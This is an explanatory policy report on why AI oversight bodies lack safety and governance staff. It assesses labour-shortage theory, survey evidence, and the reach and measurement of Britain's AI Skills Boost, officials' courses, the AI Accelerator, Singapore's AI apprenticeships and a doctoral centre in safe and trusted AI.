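# Public AI training and the shortage of AI safety and governance staff: what national programmes can and cannot fix

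## Which skilled people do AI oversight bodies lack?

An AI oversight body is a public organisation that tests, regulates or inspects artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One example is the UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It examines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and gets access to some of them before public release. Another is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under European Union law. Many older regulators of medical devices, banks or personal data are also AI oversight bodies, because they now come across AI in the firms and products they supervise.

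Governments pay for two broad kinds of AI training. General training consists of short courses that teach workers or officials to use AI tools. Specialist programmes last months or years and prepare people for technical or regulatory AI jobs. Whether either kind helps an oversight body depends on why the body is short of staff, and a lack of trained people is only one possible reason.

### What the work involves

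Oversight draws on two fields. AI safety is technical work to find out whether AI systems can cause serious harm and to prevent that harm. AI governance covers the rules, institutions and checks that determine how people build and use AI, and the work of running them.

The basic task on the safety side is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. To find out whether a model could help someone break into a company's network, an oversight body's staff build a practice network, give the model an attacker's tools, and count how often it gets in over many attempts. If it never gets in, they still have to work out whether the model lacks the skill or they set up the test badly. Researchers design such tests and interpret the results, while engineers write the software that runs them and keep the model from reaching anything outside the practice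 network.

AI oversight bodies also need specialists from other fields to judge what some test results mean. A security specialist is needed to judge whether an attack that worked on a practice network would work on a real one, and a biologist with laboratory experience to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would help anyone. Most people with this knowledge have made their careers outside AI.

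AI systems need monitoring after release as well as testing before it. Peter Wallich, a former senior risk adviser at the UK AI Security Institute, points out in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some risks appear only once companies and public agencies are using a system. Inspectors ask developers for records, check that companies actually use the safeguards they described, and work out what happened after an incident. Lawyers and policy staff write the rules that give inspectors these powers, and they need enough technical knowledge to tell a serious test from a superficial one. Procurement staff have a less visible oversight role when a ministry buys an AI product, because they decide what evidence the seller must provide.

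### What counts as a shortage

Employers and politicians use the word "shortage" loosely. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines it strictly as a lasting situation in which employers in a particular place and time want more workers than are available and willing to work at the going pay and conditions.

In a textbook market such a gap closes by itself. Employers who cannot hire raise pay, more people enter the occupation, and some employers decide they can manage with fewer staff. In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), Arrow and Capron asked why the shortage of American engineers and scientists seemed to last. Köllő, Nagy and Tóth summarise their answer in *How to Define Labour Shortage*: demand kept rising quickly while pay reacted slowly, so each pay rise closed only part of a gap that had already widened again.

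Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked occupations at once. For a single occupation it reduces to something short. Let employers want *e* more people each year at unchanged pay. Let each extra pound of salary bring *a* more people into the work and lead employers to want *b* fewer. And let employers raise salaries by *k* pounds a year for every post they cannot fill. If *X* is the number of unfilled posts, then

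rate of change of *X* = *e* − *k*(*a* + *b*)*X*

so that *X* climbs from zero towards a limit of *e* / [*k*(*a* + *b*)] and stays there for as long as demand keeps growing.

In an invented example, demand grows by 50 posts a year, each extra £1,000 of salary closes the gap by 10 posts, and employers raise salaries by £50 a year for each unfilled post. The shortage settles at 100 posts. If employers add only £25, it settles at 200. Salaries eventually rise by £5,000 a year in both cases, so pay growth alone doesn't show how large the shortage is. If employers never raise pay, the gap grows by 50 posts every year.

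The last case matters most for the public sector, where ministries often set pay on fixed scales that individual managers cannot change. Köllő and colleagues note that the speed of reaction depends on such institutional arrangements.

However, Arrow and Capron's definition counts only jobs that an employer is offering, so a regulator with no money for AI inspectors has no shortage. Barnow and colleagues credit Arrow and Capron with a separate term for such cases, the "social demand shortage", in which the market supplies fewer workers than society would like. Blank and Stigler, two economists who studied the same engineers in 1957, had already rejected this use of the word because it lacked clear criteria. Their objection also applies to AI, since there is no agreed figure for how many AI inspectors a country needs. But without some such concept, a regulator with no AI staff and no vacancies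 would look fully staffed. Unfilled vacancies and unfunded posts also call for different remedies. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, distinguish five meanings of "shortage" for scientists and engineers, and only one of them, in which supply falls behind market demand, describes a shortage that itself prompts more people to train.

### Three causes that look alike

A vacancy looks the same whatever its cause. One possible cause is that too few trained people exist anywhere. Barnow and colleagues give the example of physicians, whose numbers cannot rise quickly even when the need is clear, because training takes many years. In such cases, public money for specialist programmes addresses the shortage itself, though slowly.

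Alternatively, enough trained people may exist but choose other employers. In that case, more training adds to the pool that every employer hires from, and an oversight body gains only the new graduates who prefer it to a technology company.

The remaining possibility is that the body has no post it can fill. The finance ministry may not have paid for one, or hiring rules may exclude the people who would accept it. Wallich mentions British security clearance, which can shut out experts who have not lived in the country for long. Barnow and colleagues give the example of American home care. The work needs little training, so a lack of trained people should never last, but they had found in earlier research that government reimbursement rules often made it hard to recruit and keep staff.

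Separating these causes would require records of how many applicants for each post were good enough to appoint, how many people turned down an offer and why, and how many posts the body asked for compared with how many it got. Employer surveys seldom collect any of this. Their questions are mostly about whether hiring is difficult, and Köllő and colleagues warn against taking the answers at face value. In Hungarian industry, more than 80% of firms complained of a labour shortage while vacancies stood at barely 2%. Köllő and colleagues also cite research showing that Russian firms that complained of shortages were less efficient than average, paid less, and did not raise wages in response. Vacancy counts, on the other hand, can understate shortages, because some employers never advertise a job when they assume that nobody suitable would apply.

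### What private employers report

Gardiner & Theobald, a consultancy, surveyed British employers of AI staff for DSIT in early 2025, and the government published the results in January 2026. The *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* went to 3,940 organisations, and 119 (3%) replied. The consultancy acknowledges that the sample may be biased because organisations chose whether to answer. Of the respondents, 93% were small or medium-sized, two-thirds were developing AI products to sell, and half were in London. The consultants also interviewed 20 people.

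In the survey, 35% of organisations had at least one AI vacancy that was hard to fill, down from 69% in a similar survey in 2020. Only 66 organisations answered that question, so 35% is about 23 employers. The two main barriers listed in the executive summary were candidates having too little work experience (31%) and too little technical skill (30%).

In the fuller list of reasons, however, 39 of the 64 organisations that answered blamed a lack of suitable candidates and 24 blamed competition from other employers. Twenty cited work experience, 19 cited technical skill, and 16 said that candidates wanted too much money. At most 42 organisations can have had a hard-to-fill vacancy, even if the 35% refers to the whole sample of 119, so some of the 64 answers probably came from firms that eventually filled their posts.

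"Lack of suitable candidates" could mean that the people do not exist or that they did not apply at the salary on offer. "Competition from other employers" points more clearly to trained people going elsewhere, and interviewees described losing staff to companies that paid more. The survey therefore contains evidence of both a shortage of trained people and uncompetitive pay, but it cannot be used to measure one against the other. It provides almost no evidence on unfunded posts, because it covers vacancies that firms had money to fill. The evidence on hiring rules is limited to some interviewees working on defence and government contracts, who said that residence requirements for security clearance kept foreign recruits off projects.

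In 2020, 65% of respondents blamed a lack of technical skill for their unfilled jobs, compared with 30% in 2025. Gardiner & Theobald take this as a sign that AI education has improved dramatically, but the samples are small and self-selected, so part of the fall may simply reflect which firms answered. Specialist AI professionals accounted for 44% of the hard-to-fill vacancies and AI leaders for 42%, leaving only 14% for people whose jobs merely involve AI. A course can train a beginner within a year or two but cannot provide ten years' experience, so if oversight bodies need senior staff as much as these firms do, new graduates will fill few of the gaps directly.

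Whether oversight bodies resemble these firms is an open question. Gardiner & Theobald asked about eight technical skills, among them programming, data management and user experience. The list left out evaluation, security testing and biology, and the survey did not treat the law of AI as a skill. Respondents were mostly looking for people to build products. Other research has the same limitation. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bellamy, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), a study for DSIT and the British culture ministry, combined job advertisements, patents, a public survey and rounds of expert judgement, but it covered AI skills across the economy. Barnow and colleagues described this problem long before the current demand for AI staff. American statistics put all computer programmers into one occupation, while employers want people who know a particular programming language. Evaluation researchers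 are a much smaller group than programmers, so a survey of "AI jobs" can easily miss them.

### What British government bodies report

Evidence from inside government comes closer to oversight bodies, though it is mostly about adopting AI rather than overseeing it. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023 for its report *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). According to Local Government Lawyer's *Legal risks are keeping Government bodies from embracing AI, survey shows*, the survey went to every main department and most arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers) spending more than about £83 million a year. Eighty-seven replied, and 70% of them said that difficulty recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to adopting AI.

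The question was about using AI in public services. The auditors say they did not cover the regulation of AI in the wider economy, and a small regulator could fall below the spending threshold. The 70% also combines recruiting and keeping staff, so it does not distinguish skilled people who never joined from those who joined and left.

The supporting figures are more useful for telling the causes apart. The National Audit Office had earlier found that public sector pay did not attract the talent the government needed for its digital plans, and had counted over 4,000 vacancies in digital, data and technology roles by October 2022. Vacancies are approved posts, so a lack of posts was not the problem for those roles. The office also reports an estimate that contractors, agency workers and temporary staff make up a third of the civil service's digital and data professionals. A simple lack of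 trained people does not easily explain this, since many people with digital skills evidently do work for the government, but not as permanent civil servants. The estimate does not show how many of them could test a frontier model.

The auditors came closest to examining oversight work when they asked how public bodies check their own AI. Only 30% of the bodies had risk and quality procedures that explicitly covered AI, and a further 46% planned to introduce them. Officials were still considering how to help public bodies carry out technical checks on AI products they had bought. This is work for inspectors and procurement staff, and at many bodies it had barely begun, so vacancy counts will miss the jobs that nobody has designed yet.

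A year later, the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, complained in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) of a shortage of digital and data skills that it had raised repeatedly before. It doubted that DSIT's planned reforms would be enough. FutureScot's *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges to AI* reports that about half of the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. It also reports that 70% of departments were struggling to recruit or retain AI staff, but this matches the auditors' figure and is almost certainly the same one, not a second measurement.

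Half of the advertised roles went unfilled, which rules out a lack of funding for those particular roles. The figure does not show whether good candidates were absent, turned the job down or gave up during a slow process. The MPs leaned towards competition from other employers as the explanation. The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit* quotes them on civil service pay that cannot match the private sector, and on a need for more technical roles in government. Recruitment campaign statistics could not have revealed that shortage of posts.

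In a letter to the Cabinet Office asking for a reply by 23 March 2026, the Public Accounts Committee still listed a lack of skills among the fundamental barriers to benefiting from AI. In the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), dated 11 May, DSIT's most senior official set out the government's plans, which include raising digital, data and cyber staff from 5% to 10% of the civil service by 2030. In Arrow and Capron's terms this is a large rise in demand, and unless pay and training keep up, the number of unfilled posts is likely to grow before it shrinks. The target also covers digital staff of every kind, so a department could meet it without hiring anyone who can evaluate an AI model.

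### How many people work on AI safety

The most recent estimate of the AI safety and governance workforce comes from a blog post by the researcher Stephen McAleese. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations working on technical AI safety, estimates the staff of each for every year from 2010 to 2025, and arrives at about 600 full-time equivalents (part-time jobs added together into whole ones). A parallel list for policy, governance and advocacy comes to about 500 people at 49 organisations, for a worldwide total of around 1,100.

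Frontline staff who deliver public services number about 290,000 and make up over half of the British civil service, according to Wired-GOV's *Upskill civil servants so they can effectively use artificial intelligence* (2025). If 5% of the service works in digital roles, that is fewer than 29,000 people. Everyone on McAleese's two lists, across all countries, would equal roughly one twenty-fifth of that number. General statistics on digital staff could therefore look healthy even if a government had almost no one working on AI safety.

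McAleese's trend lines show the number of technical staff growing by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. He had put the whole field at about 400 people in 2022, and reaching 1,100 in 2025 would need growth of around 40% a year. At his own average rates, the 2025 total implies about 570 people in 2022. The later count probably included more organisations, so part of the apparent increase comes from better counting. For governance research, he also counted the people who list "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profile. That number rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, but the label is easy to add and is weak evidence of what someone's job is.

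The totals could easily be too low. Writing about his earlier estimate, McAleese suspected that safety research in universities had grown faster than the new specialist organisations, in which case the true number could be much higher. Safety organisations also recruit from the same pool as AI companies. One reader of the 2025 post guessed, from staff numbers at the leading companies and the volume of published papers, that work on making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If this rough guess is right, safety organisations have been growing more slowly than the employers they compete with.

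None of this explains why the field is small. McAleese counted only people who already have safety jobs, so his lists leave out qualified people who couldn't find one and posts that organisations failed to fill. His count of 1,100 could therefore reflect a shortage of capable people or a shortage of money to employ them.

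## What does free AI training for workers and officials achieve?

General AI training reaches far more people than specialist programmes do, but few of its trainees will ever test or regulate an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 21 of its members and found that 14 had paid for training specifically about AI. Nine of those wanted to develop AI professionals and seven wanted to raise public AI literacy, so at least two wanted both. The OECD uses "AI literacy" to mean the ability to use AI tools, work with them and judge them critically, and it expects most workers to need nothing more. Oversight bodies need people with much deeper skills, so general training can help them mostly indirectly, for instance by producing officials who handle AI carefully or managers who question a seller's claims.

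### What AI Skills Boost teaches

The largest British scheme is AI Skills Boost, which the government runs with technology companies and other employers. Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced it in June 2025 with a target of training 7.5 million workers by 2030. The government has since raised the target to 10 million (UK government, *AI Skills Boost*, 2026). In January 2026 it opened a set of free online courses to every adult in the country. The courses are on the AI Skills Hub, a website that the consultancy PwC UK designed with the public agency Innovate UK (PwC UK, 2026).

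The shortest courses take less than 20 minutes and teach people to use AI tools for drafting text, creating content and doing administrative work, according to the government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*. Ministers presented AI Skills Boost as the biggest targeted training programme since the founding of the Open University, Britain's main distance-learning university. The comparison is based on the number of people and ignores the years a degree takes. About 2 million people hold Open University degrees, and AI Skills Boost aims to reach 10 million workers.

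Skills England, the government's skills agency, wrote a benchmark for the courses. Its chair, Smith (2026), lists the benchmark's four skills in *AI Skills Boost*: understanding the risks and consequences of using AI, writing prompts and adjusting settings, reading trends from simple AI dashboards, and automating routine tasks. Anyone who completes a benchmarked course receives a virtual badge to put on a CV. Three of the skills are about operating a tool. The one on risk comes closest to oversight, but it concerns a worker's own use of AI, and workers can earn the badge without knowing what an evaluation is.

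### Who should write the courses

Smith's argument for a common baseline starts from a real problem. Skills England's research with Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London, found that many employers, especially small ones, did not understand what "AI skills" meant or what their staff needed to learn. A shared definition helps employers specify the skills they want and applicants show that they have them. According to the government, only 21% of British workers feel confident using AI at work. Relying on industry also keeps public spending low. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that the companies deliver the courses at no cost to government (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

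In *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'*, Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026) object to what the companies teach. They point out that the 14 foundation courses all come from big American organisations and train people on those organisations' platforms. In their view, such courses turn people into better workers and customers. They found nothing in the courses about people's rights, how to negotiate the use of AI at work, or whether to use AI for a task at all. They want the government to fund independent materials and local organisations that already teach digital literacy.

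Some evidence supports the charge that training also serves as marketing. IBM (2026), a founding partner, advertises a learning pathway that includes exercises on watsonx, its own AI product. In December 2026 the government announced a support package for small firms, in which Intuit, another founding partner, offers a free training module alongside 75% off its bookkeeping software. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) describes this as building on AI Skills Boost.

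Still, a clerk whose employer has already bought Microsoft's Copilot probably learns more from a lesson on Copilot than from a general lecture on AI. The objection to training by vendors is most convincing on risk, because a company has little reason to teach people when its product is the wrong choice. Not knowing this wastes some of a worker's time, but it is more serious for an official deciding whether a ministry should buy the product, who has only the seller's account of its limits.

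A government can choose a different author for its courses. In September 2026, Canada launched free AI literacy courses for 1 million people and chose a research institute, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, to help deliver them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches free AI training program targeting 1 million Canadians* (2026). It is too early to say whether Canadians learn something that British learners do not.

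### What was wrong with the catalogue

In the Computer Weekly opinion article *The UK government’s AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, Carmi, Duarte and other critics write that Skills England had benchmarked only 14 of the Hub's 595 courses. They complain that some of the others were ten years old, did not exist or were poor-quality AI-generated material.

Patel (2026), a reporter for the further education newspaper FE Week, went through the list separately for *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’* and found that around 60% of the courses charged a fee, although nearly all of the 137 from Microsoft, Google and Amazon were free. Many entries only linked to the provider's own site. Content Design London's *AI Skills Hub* makes the same complaint and adds that the site did not meet basic accessibility needs, a serious fault in a service meant for every adult.

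The best-documented error was in a one-hour module on AI and intellectual property, which taught British users about "fair use", a doctrine of American copyright law, according to Lovelace in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub*. VinciWorks, which made the module, then accused DSIT of using it without permission and said it had never intended the course for a British audience. DSIT had paid for a catalogue without checking that the material was accurate or that the department had the right to list it, as a buyer who understood the product would normally do.

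### The skills toolkit and five ways to judge training

The government had run into trouble with free online courses before. In 2020, during the pandemic, the Department for Education spent more than £1 million on a "skills toolkit", a website that pointed people to free digital and numeracy courses. FE Week later revealed that the published take-up figures counted web visits as "registrations" and, for some courses, three minutes on a page as a "completion". Patel reports that the data misled Parliament about the scheme's success. The Office for Statistics Regulation raised concerns, and the department stopped publishing the data for a time. The platform closed after two years.

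The toolkit's managers were measuring interest in a website and reporting it as training. Training can be judged at five levels, each harder to measure than the one before. Registration shows that someone signed up. Completion shows that they reached whatever point the provider treats as the end. To measure learning, the provider has to test people, ideally before and after the course. To measure use at work, someone has to check months later whether the trainee does anything differently. The fifth level is how much of that difference the training caused, which requires a comparison with similar people who did not take the course.

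Numbers can fall sharply even between the first two levels. Ghana's One Million Coders Programme, which teaches digital skills including AI, had 141,954 registered accounts, 27,782 active learners and 5,812 course completions by 2 August 2026, according to MyJoyOnline's *One million coders programme records 141,954 registrations, 27,782 active learners* (2026). That is about one completion for every 24 accounts, although many learners were still partway through a course.

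The British government's main claim for AI Skills Boost is a count of completed courses. DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* gives a total of 1,001,147, from data that industry partners supplied in January 2026. A person who finished five courses is counted five times, so if the average learner took two and a half, the total would represent about 400,000 people. According to Patel, the total includes the partner companies' own employees, and DSIT refused to break it down by company or course, citing "commercial sensitivity". The companies also finished most of this training before Skills England announced its benchmark, so the figure is not evidence about the courses that the agency checked.

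Figures for the Hub are much lower. In a second answer on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT in the House of Lords on 19 March 2026, said the Hub had 55,952 registered learners. By 24 April the number was 65,965, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At that rate, about 278 new learners a day, the Hub would have around 540,000 by the end of 2030, or 5% of the target. Companies also train people on their own platforms and in workshops, so nearly all of the progress towards 10 million depends on numbers that the companies report about themselves. Both parliamentary questions asked about course completions, but neither answer gave a completion figure for the Hub.

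There is little evidence of what the training achieves beyond completion. Lloyd said that DSIT would judge value for money with usage data, surveys on skills and employability, and measures of productivity. When asked how the government assesses training providers, Narayan listed several programmes under evaluation, including conversion courses, apprenticeships and bootcamps. He did not list AI Skills Boost, and said only that the government "continues to track delivery". Pearson (2026), an education company that joined as a partner in June 2026, promised to help move the scheme from participation to "verified workforce readiness", which suggests that the scheme had measured participation until then.

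The closest thing to evidence on use at work is a Skills England report on what makes AI training effective. It draws on insights from more than 150 employers, according to FE News' *New tools will help Employers Maximise AI Productivity Gains*. Their accounts describe what worked for them and do not track people who took the free courses.

A comparison group is especially important here because the partner companies were training people long before AI Skills Boost existed. Microsoft's UK chief executive said in the government's announcement that the company had already trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in the UK. Some of the programme's million completions would surely have happened without it, but nobody has estimated how many.

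### Training for officials

Courses for public servants are closer to oversight because their students may buy AI systems or rely on them to make decisions about people's lives. InnovateUS, an American training provider, has taught more than 250,000 public servants, including 32,981 in Washington, DC and 29,000 in Indiana. The total includes courses in design and data analysis as well as AI. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, published in October 2026, introduces the first report from the provider's research arm, the Observatory of Public Sector AI. It describes the findings on confidence after training as encouraging and says the next question to study is whether the training changes everyday work or improves services.

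Confidence is a weak measure of learning. An official can finish a course feeling much more able to use a chatbot without getting any better at noticing its mistakes, and the added confidence could even lead them to check its answers less. When the Observatory started, The Living Library said its "core hypothesis" was that training leads to better services, and that hypothesis is still untested. InnovateUS also has an interest in the result, because the Observatory is studying InnovateUS's own courses.

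As an example of benefits, Reboot Democracy cites Pennsylvania, where 175 state employees were trained to use ChatGPT responsibly and reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. This is evidence about use at work, but the employees estimated the time themselves. The figure also combines the effects of the training and the tool, so untrained colleagues with the same access might have reported similar savings.

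Abu Dhabi's government plans to train about 23,000 employees in AI by early 2027. OpenAI is helping design the curriculum, Microsoft supports the lessons on Copilot, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is developing one-to-one sessions, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to train 23,000 government employees in AI by 2027* (2026). Staff learn which kinds of government data they may enter into an AI system and which they must never share. Later courses will cover specific functions such as tax, procurement and law.

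The Abu Dhabi government already has 35,000 Copilot licences, so even if it meets its training target on time, at least about 12,000 licence holders will not have taken the course. The director in charge of the programme said that a tool ten times better might appear a month after someone learns the current one. If so, lessons on particular products will go out of date quickly, while rules about confidential data should last longer.

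In the UK, the National School of Government and Public Services opened its first campus in York in October 2026. It will offer all civil servants AI training, from cutting clerical work to cloud engineering, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minister launches new campus for National School of Government* (2026). The Cabinet Office wants the training to help officials deploy more AI, and its announcement does not mention courses in testing or regulating AI. A separate scheme, the AI Accelerator, retrains civil servants for more technical work. The school will also bring training in-house over time, which could reduce its reliance on vendors for content.

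### What randomised trials of job training found

A comparison group helps show how much of a change a course caused. Suppose that 60% of the officials who took a course use an AI tool every week a year later, and 50% of similar officials who never took it do the same. The course then changed the habits of only ten people in every hundred. Finding similar officials is difficult, because people who volunteer for AI courses are often the ones who would have tried the tools anyway. Researchers solve this by choosing at random which applicants get a place, so that the two groups differ only by chance.

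No one appears to have measured the effects of the large free AI courses against a comparison group, but economists have done so for other job training. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that prepare low-paid workers for jobs in a particular industry, such as health care or information technology. After training, participants earned between a little over a tenth and about a third more than the comparison groups. The gains came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations as well as from getting more of them into work.

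The successful programmes shared several features. Staff screened applicants for basic skills and motivation. The courses taught skills for a specific occupation, along with interview skills and workplace behaviour, and often led to a certificate that employers in the industry recognised. Participants got help with practical problems that might have made them drop out, and the organisers worked closely with employers who were hiring. Each trial tested the whole package, so it is hard to say how much any one feature contributed. Katz and colleagues think that certificates in transferable skills matter, partly because employers have little reason to pay to teach such skills when a competitor can hire the trainee away.

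AI Skills Boost has few of these features. It accepts everyone, can take as little as 20 minutes, and does not lead to a particular job. It awards a badge, but a hiring manager learns little from one that almost anyone can earn in an afternoon. The trials therefore give no reason to expect short general courses to raise earnings, though they do not prove that such courses achieve nothing.

The results may not carry over to AI specialists either. Participants in the trials were mostly low-paid workers, held back partly by a lack of access to entry-level jobs that can be learned within months. Most of the hard-to-fill AI vacancies in Gardiner & Theobald's survey were for specialists and leaders, who take longer than a few months to train.

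Earnings are also the wrong measure of whether training helps to staff oversight bodies. A programme that moved all its graduates into the best-paid AI jobs would score very well in a trial that measured earnings, but if those jobs were at technology companies, regulators would be no better staffed. A useful trial for oversight bodies would also record where people worked and for how long.

### What general training can give oversight bodies

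The most plausible benefit is fewer mistakes by people who use AI inside government. Reboot Democracy describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The worker pasted in confidential details about the family and did not notice that the chatbot had played down signs of danger. Abu Dhabi's lessons on confidential data address the first error. The second is harder to prevent, because noticing it required knowing the case well and distrusting fluent text. One case cannot show how often training would prevent such errors, but a short course on what not to share is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it prevents only a few.

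Training could also help inspectors, because users such as caseworkers and nurses are likely to be the first to see a fault in an AI system. If they recognise the fault and know where to report it, the oversight body doesn't have to find it by itself. This works only if the body has staff who can investigate the reports, so training more users might increase a short-staffed body's workload before reducing it.

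The case for training buyers is stronger, since most of the public bodies that the National Audit Office surveyed had no procedures of their own for checking AI. A procurement officer with basic knowledge can ask how a seller tested the product, on whom, and what happens when it fails. But the Skills England benchmark does not include questioning a seller, and a vendor's course is unlikely to teach it. The independent literacy teaching that Carmi and colleagues want would probably prepare buyers better than the present foundation courses.

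General training does not prepare people to do the oversight body's work. The benchmark does not cover designing a test of a frontier model, judging whether a negative result means the model is harmless, or inspecting a developer's records. Expanding the scheme from one million completions to ten million would not change this, because the extra learners would take the same introductory lessons.

Free AI training takes little public money away from specialist training. The Hub contract cost about £4 million, which would pay for 40 specialists for one year at an assumed £100,000 each. That would be a large but temporary addition to a small team.

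The courses behind the million completions range from introductory AI literacy to data science and machine learning engineering, and some people who finish the advanced ones may go on to technical careers. DSIT has not published how many people have finished an advanced course, so the total cannot be used to estimate how many future specialists the programme has produced.

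## How many specialists do retraining, apprenticeships and doctoral centres produce?

Specialist programmes produce dozens of people a year, while AI Skills Boost claims a million course completions. Governments can retrain officials who already work with data (the UK's AI Accelerator), run apprenticeships (AI Singapore's AI Apprenticeship Programme) or fund doctorates (the UK's Centres for Doctoral Training). These programmes last between 12 weeks and more than four years, and their organisers publish much more about how many people finish than about where those people work afterwards.

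### Retraining serving officials

The AI Accelerator trains data scientists in the British civil service to become machine learning engineers, who turn AI models into working software. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that leads digital work across government, started it in March 2025. According to GDS's *Celebrating AI Appreciation Day with AI Accelerator* (2025), the course is for data scientists in middle-management grades and people in similar roles, who assess their own skills before they start. It takes two days a week for 12 weeks.

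Participants spend a third of that time on practical projects and hackathons (short, intensive coding events). They learn PyTorch, a common toolkit for building neural networks, and Docker, which packages a program so it runs the same way on any computer. One participant built a prototype that forecasts the output of solar panels. The lessons also cover data quality and responsible AI. The UK government's *New bootcamp upskills Whitehall coders into AI specialists* describes a major component on ethics, including transparency, accountability and bias.

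The AI Accelerator had 49 graduates after a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026). The first cohort had 25 planned places, and 24 people finished. Another 25 people, from 17 public bodies, finished in January 2026. The programme now offers its original course for data scientists, a course that trains data analysts to become data scientists, and one for engineers. Departments that want more places than the shared cohorts offer can pay for their own. The Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency was the first to do so.

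For their final projects, the second cohort worked in groups on chatbots, large language models, machine learning, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents for a language model to use in its answer. None of these themes is about testing or regulating AI. An engineer who can package and run a model can still help an oversight body write the software that runs an evaluation, but designing the test and interpreting its results require different skills.

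The course is cheap, at about £4,100 per graduate if the £200,000 that Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, lists for February 2025 to January 2026 paid for both cohorts. Staff time probably costs more, at about £7,600 per official, assuming each costs a department £70,000 a year and works 220 days. Contracts Finder (2026) lists a second contract at £706,320 over two years. That would cover about 170 more graduates at the first year's price, though the notice does not state a number of places.

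Participants return to their departments afterwards, so the programme adds skills to the civil service without adding people. A regulator benefits only if it already employs data scientists and can spare them for 24 days. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, bought an "AI Accelerator and Masterclasses" from the training company Cambridge Spark for £34,560 before tax, according to Find Tender's *AI for Accelerators Programme* (2025). That is a small expense for a regulator with a data team. GDS's account of the first year gives the number of graduates but not their later jobs, so it is unclear how many became machine learning engineers or whether any moved into oversight.

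### Apprenticeships in Singapore

AI Singapore, a national programme for AI research and training, has trained apprentices since 2018. The apprentices, all Singaporeans, get three months of intensive teaching and then spend six months on a real AI project, according to AI Singapore's *Kickstart Your AI Career*. Companies or AI Singapore itself commission the projects, and AI Singapore's full-time engineers supervise them.

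Applicants take a technical assessment and then have an interview. For the 19th batch, applications opened on 30 October 2024 and offers went out on 24 February 2025. The apprentices started in May and finished in February 2026, 16 months after applications opened. Because applicants are assessed before any training, the programme picks people who already have technical ability, much as the successful American job programmes screened their applicants.

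The National University of Singapore advertises the apprenticeship as practice in writing software for real use, running cloud systems, and keeping AI secure and reliable (NUS's *Information Session 2*). AI Singapore planned separate tracks for different job roles from the 15th batch, because some graduates had taken jobs other than AI engineering. Like the Accelerator, the apprenticeship mainly teaches people to build AI systems, but it gives them six months of practice on one system rather than the Accelerator's eight or so days of projects and hackathons.

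The first batch, in 2019, had 13 graduates. By February 2026 the total had passed 400, or roughly 60 a year. MDDI (2026), Singapore's digital ministry, told parliament that over 85% of them had taken jobs related to AI engineering and that "the remaining 15%" had joined AI Singapore. Together these shares account for every graduate, which would mean that since 2019 none had failed to find AI work, returned to study or changed career. This is hard to believe, and the ministry may have counted only graduates whose jobs it knew about. It also did not say how long after the course it had checked.

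Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, raised a related doubt about AI Singapore's claimed placement rate of over 90%. He asked what share of each recent cohort AI Singapore had hired itself, and how the ministry knew that the rate reflected real demand from employers. The next day, MDDI referred him to its earlier answer, which has no figures for individual cohorts. According to the ministry, AI Singapore has hired about 60 of its graduates. These hires are a gain for a public programme, but they work on AI Singapore's projects and help train more apprentices, and the ministry did not mention any oversight work. The other 85% are "across the economy", which could include government agencies.

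Apprentices choose their own employer when they finish, so they seem to have no duty to work for government for a set time in return for their paid training. The cost per apprentice is unclear. In 2022 Singapore announced an extra US$50 million for both the apprenticeships and a research fellowship, which has so far gone to four people, but the ministry did not say how it divided the money.

### Doctorates in safe and trusted AI

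A Centre for Doctoral Training admits doctoral students in yearly groups and teaches them together alongside their individual research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, had 16 such centres in AI by July 2022 (UKRI, 2023). One of them, the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, offers a four-year programme and belongs to King's College London and Imperial College London. Its first students came from subjects including computer science, physics, pure mathematics and sociology, and several already had a master's degree.

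The centre specialises in symbolic AI, in which people write down a system's knowledge and rules. If a warehouse robot plans its routes from written rules, a program can prove that the robot will never plan a route through a closed aisle. A frontier model has no such rules to check, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. The centre's core methods therefore do not transfer directly to the models that the AI Security Institute tests.

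The students' own research has moved closer to that work. STAI CDT's *Theses* lists a thesis on verifying neural networks and another on evaluating deception in AI agents. In 2025, a student presented a method for automatically testing language models that write code (STAI CDT, 2025). Other theses are further from oversight, such as one on what kinds of explanation people prefer from a robot.

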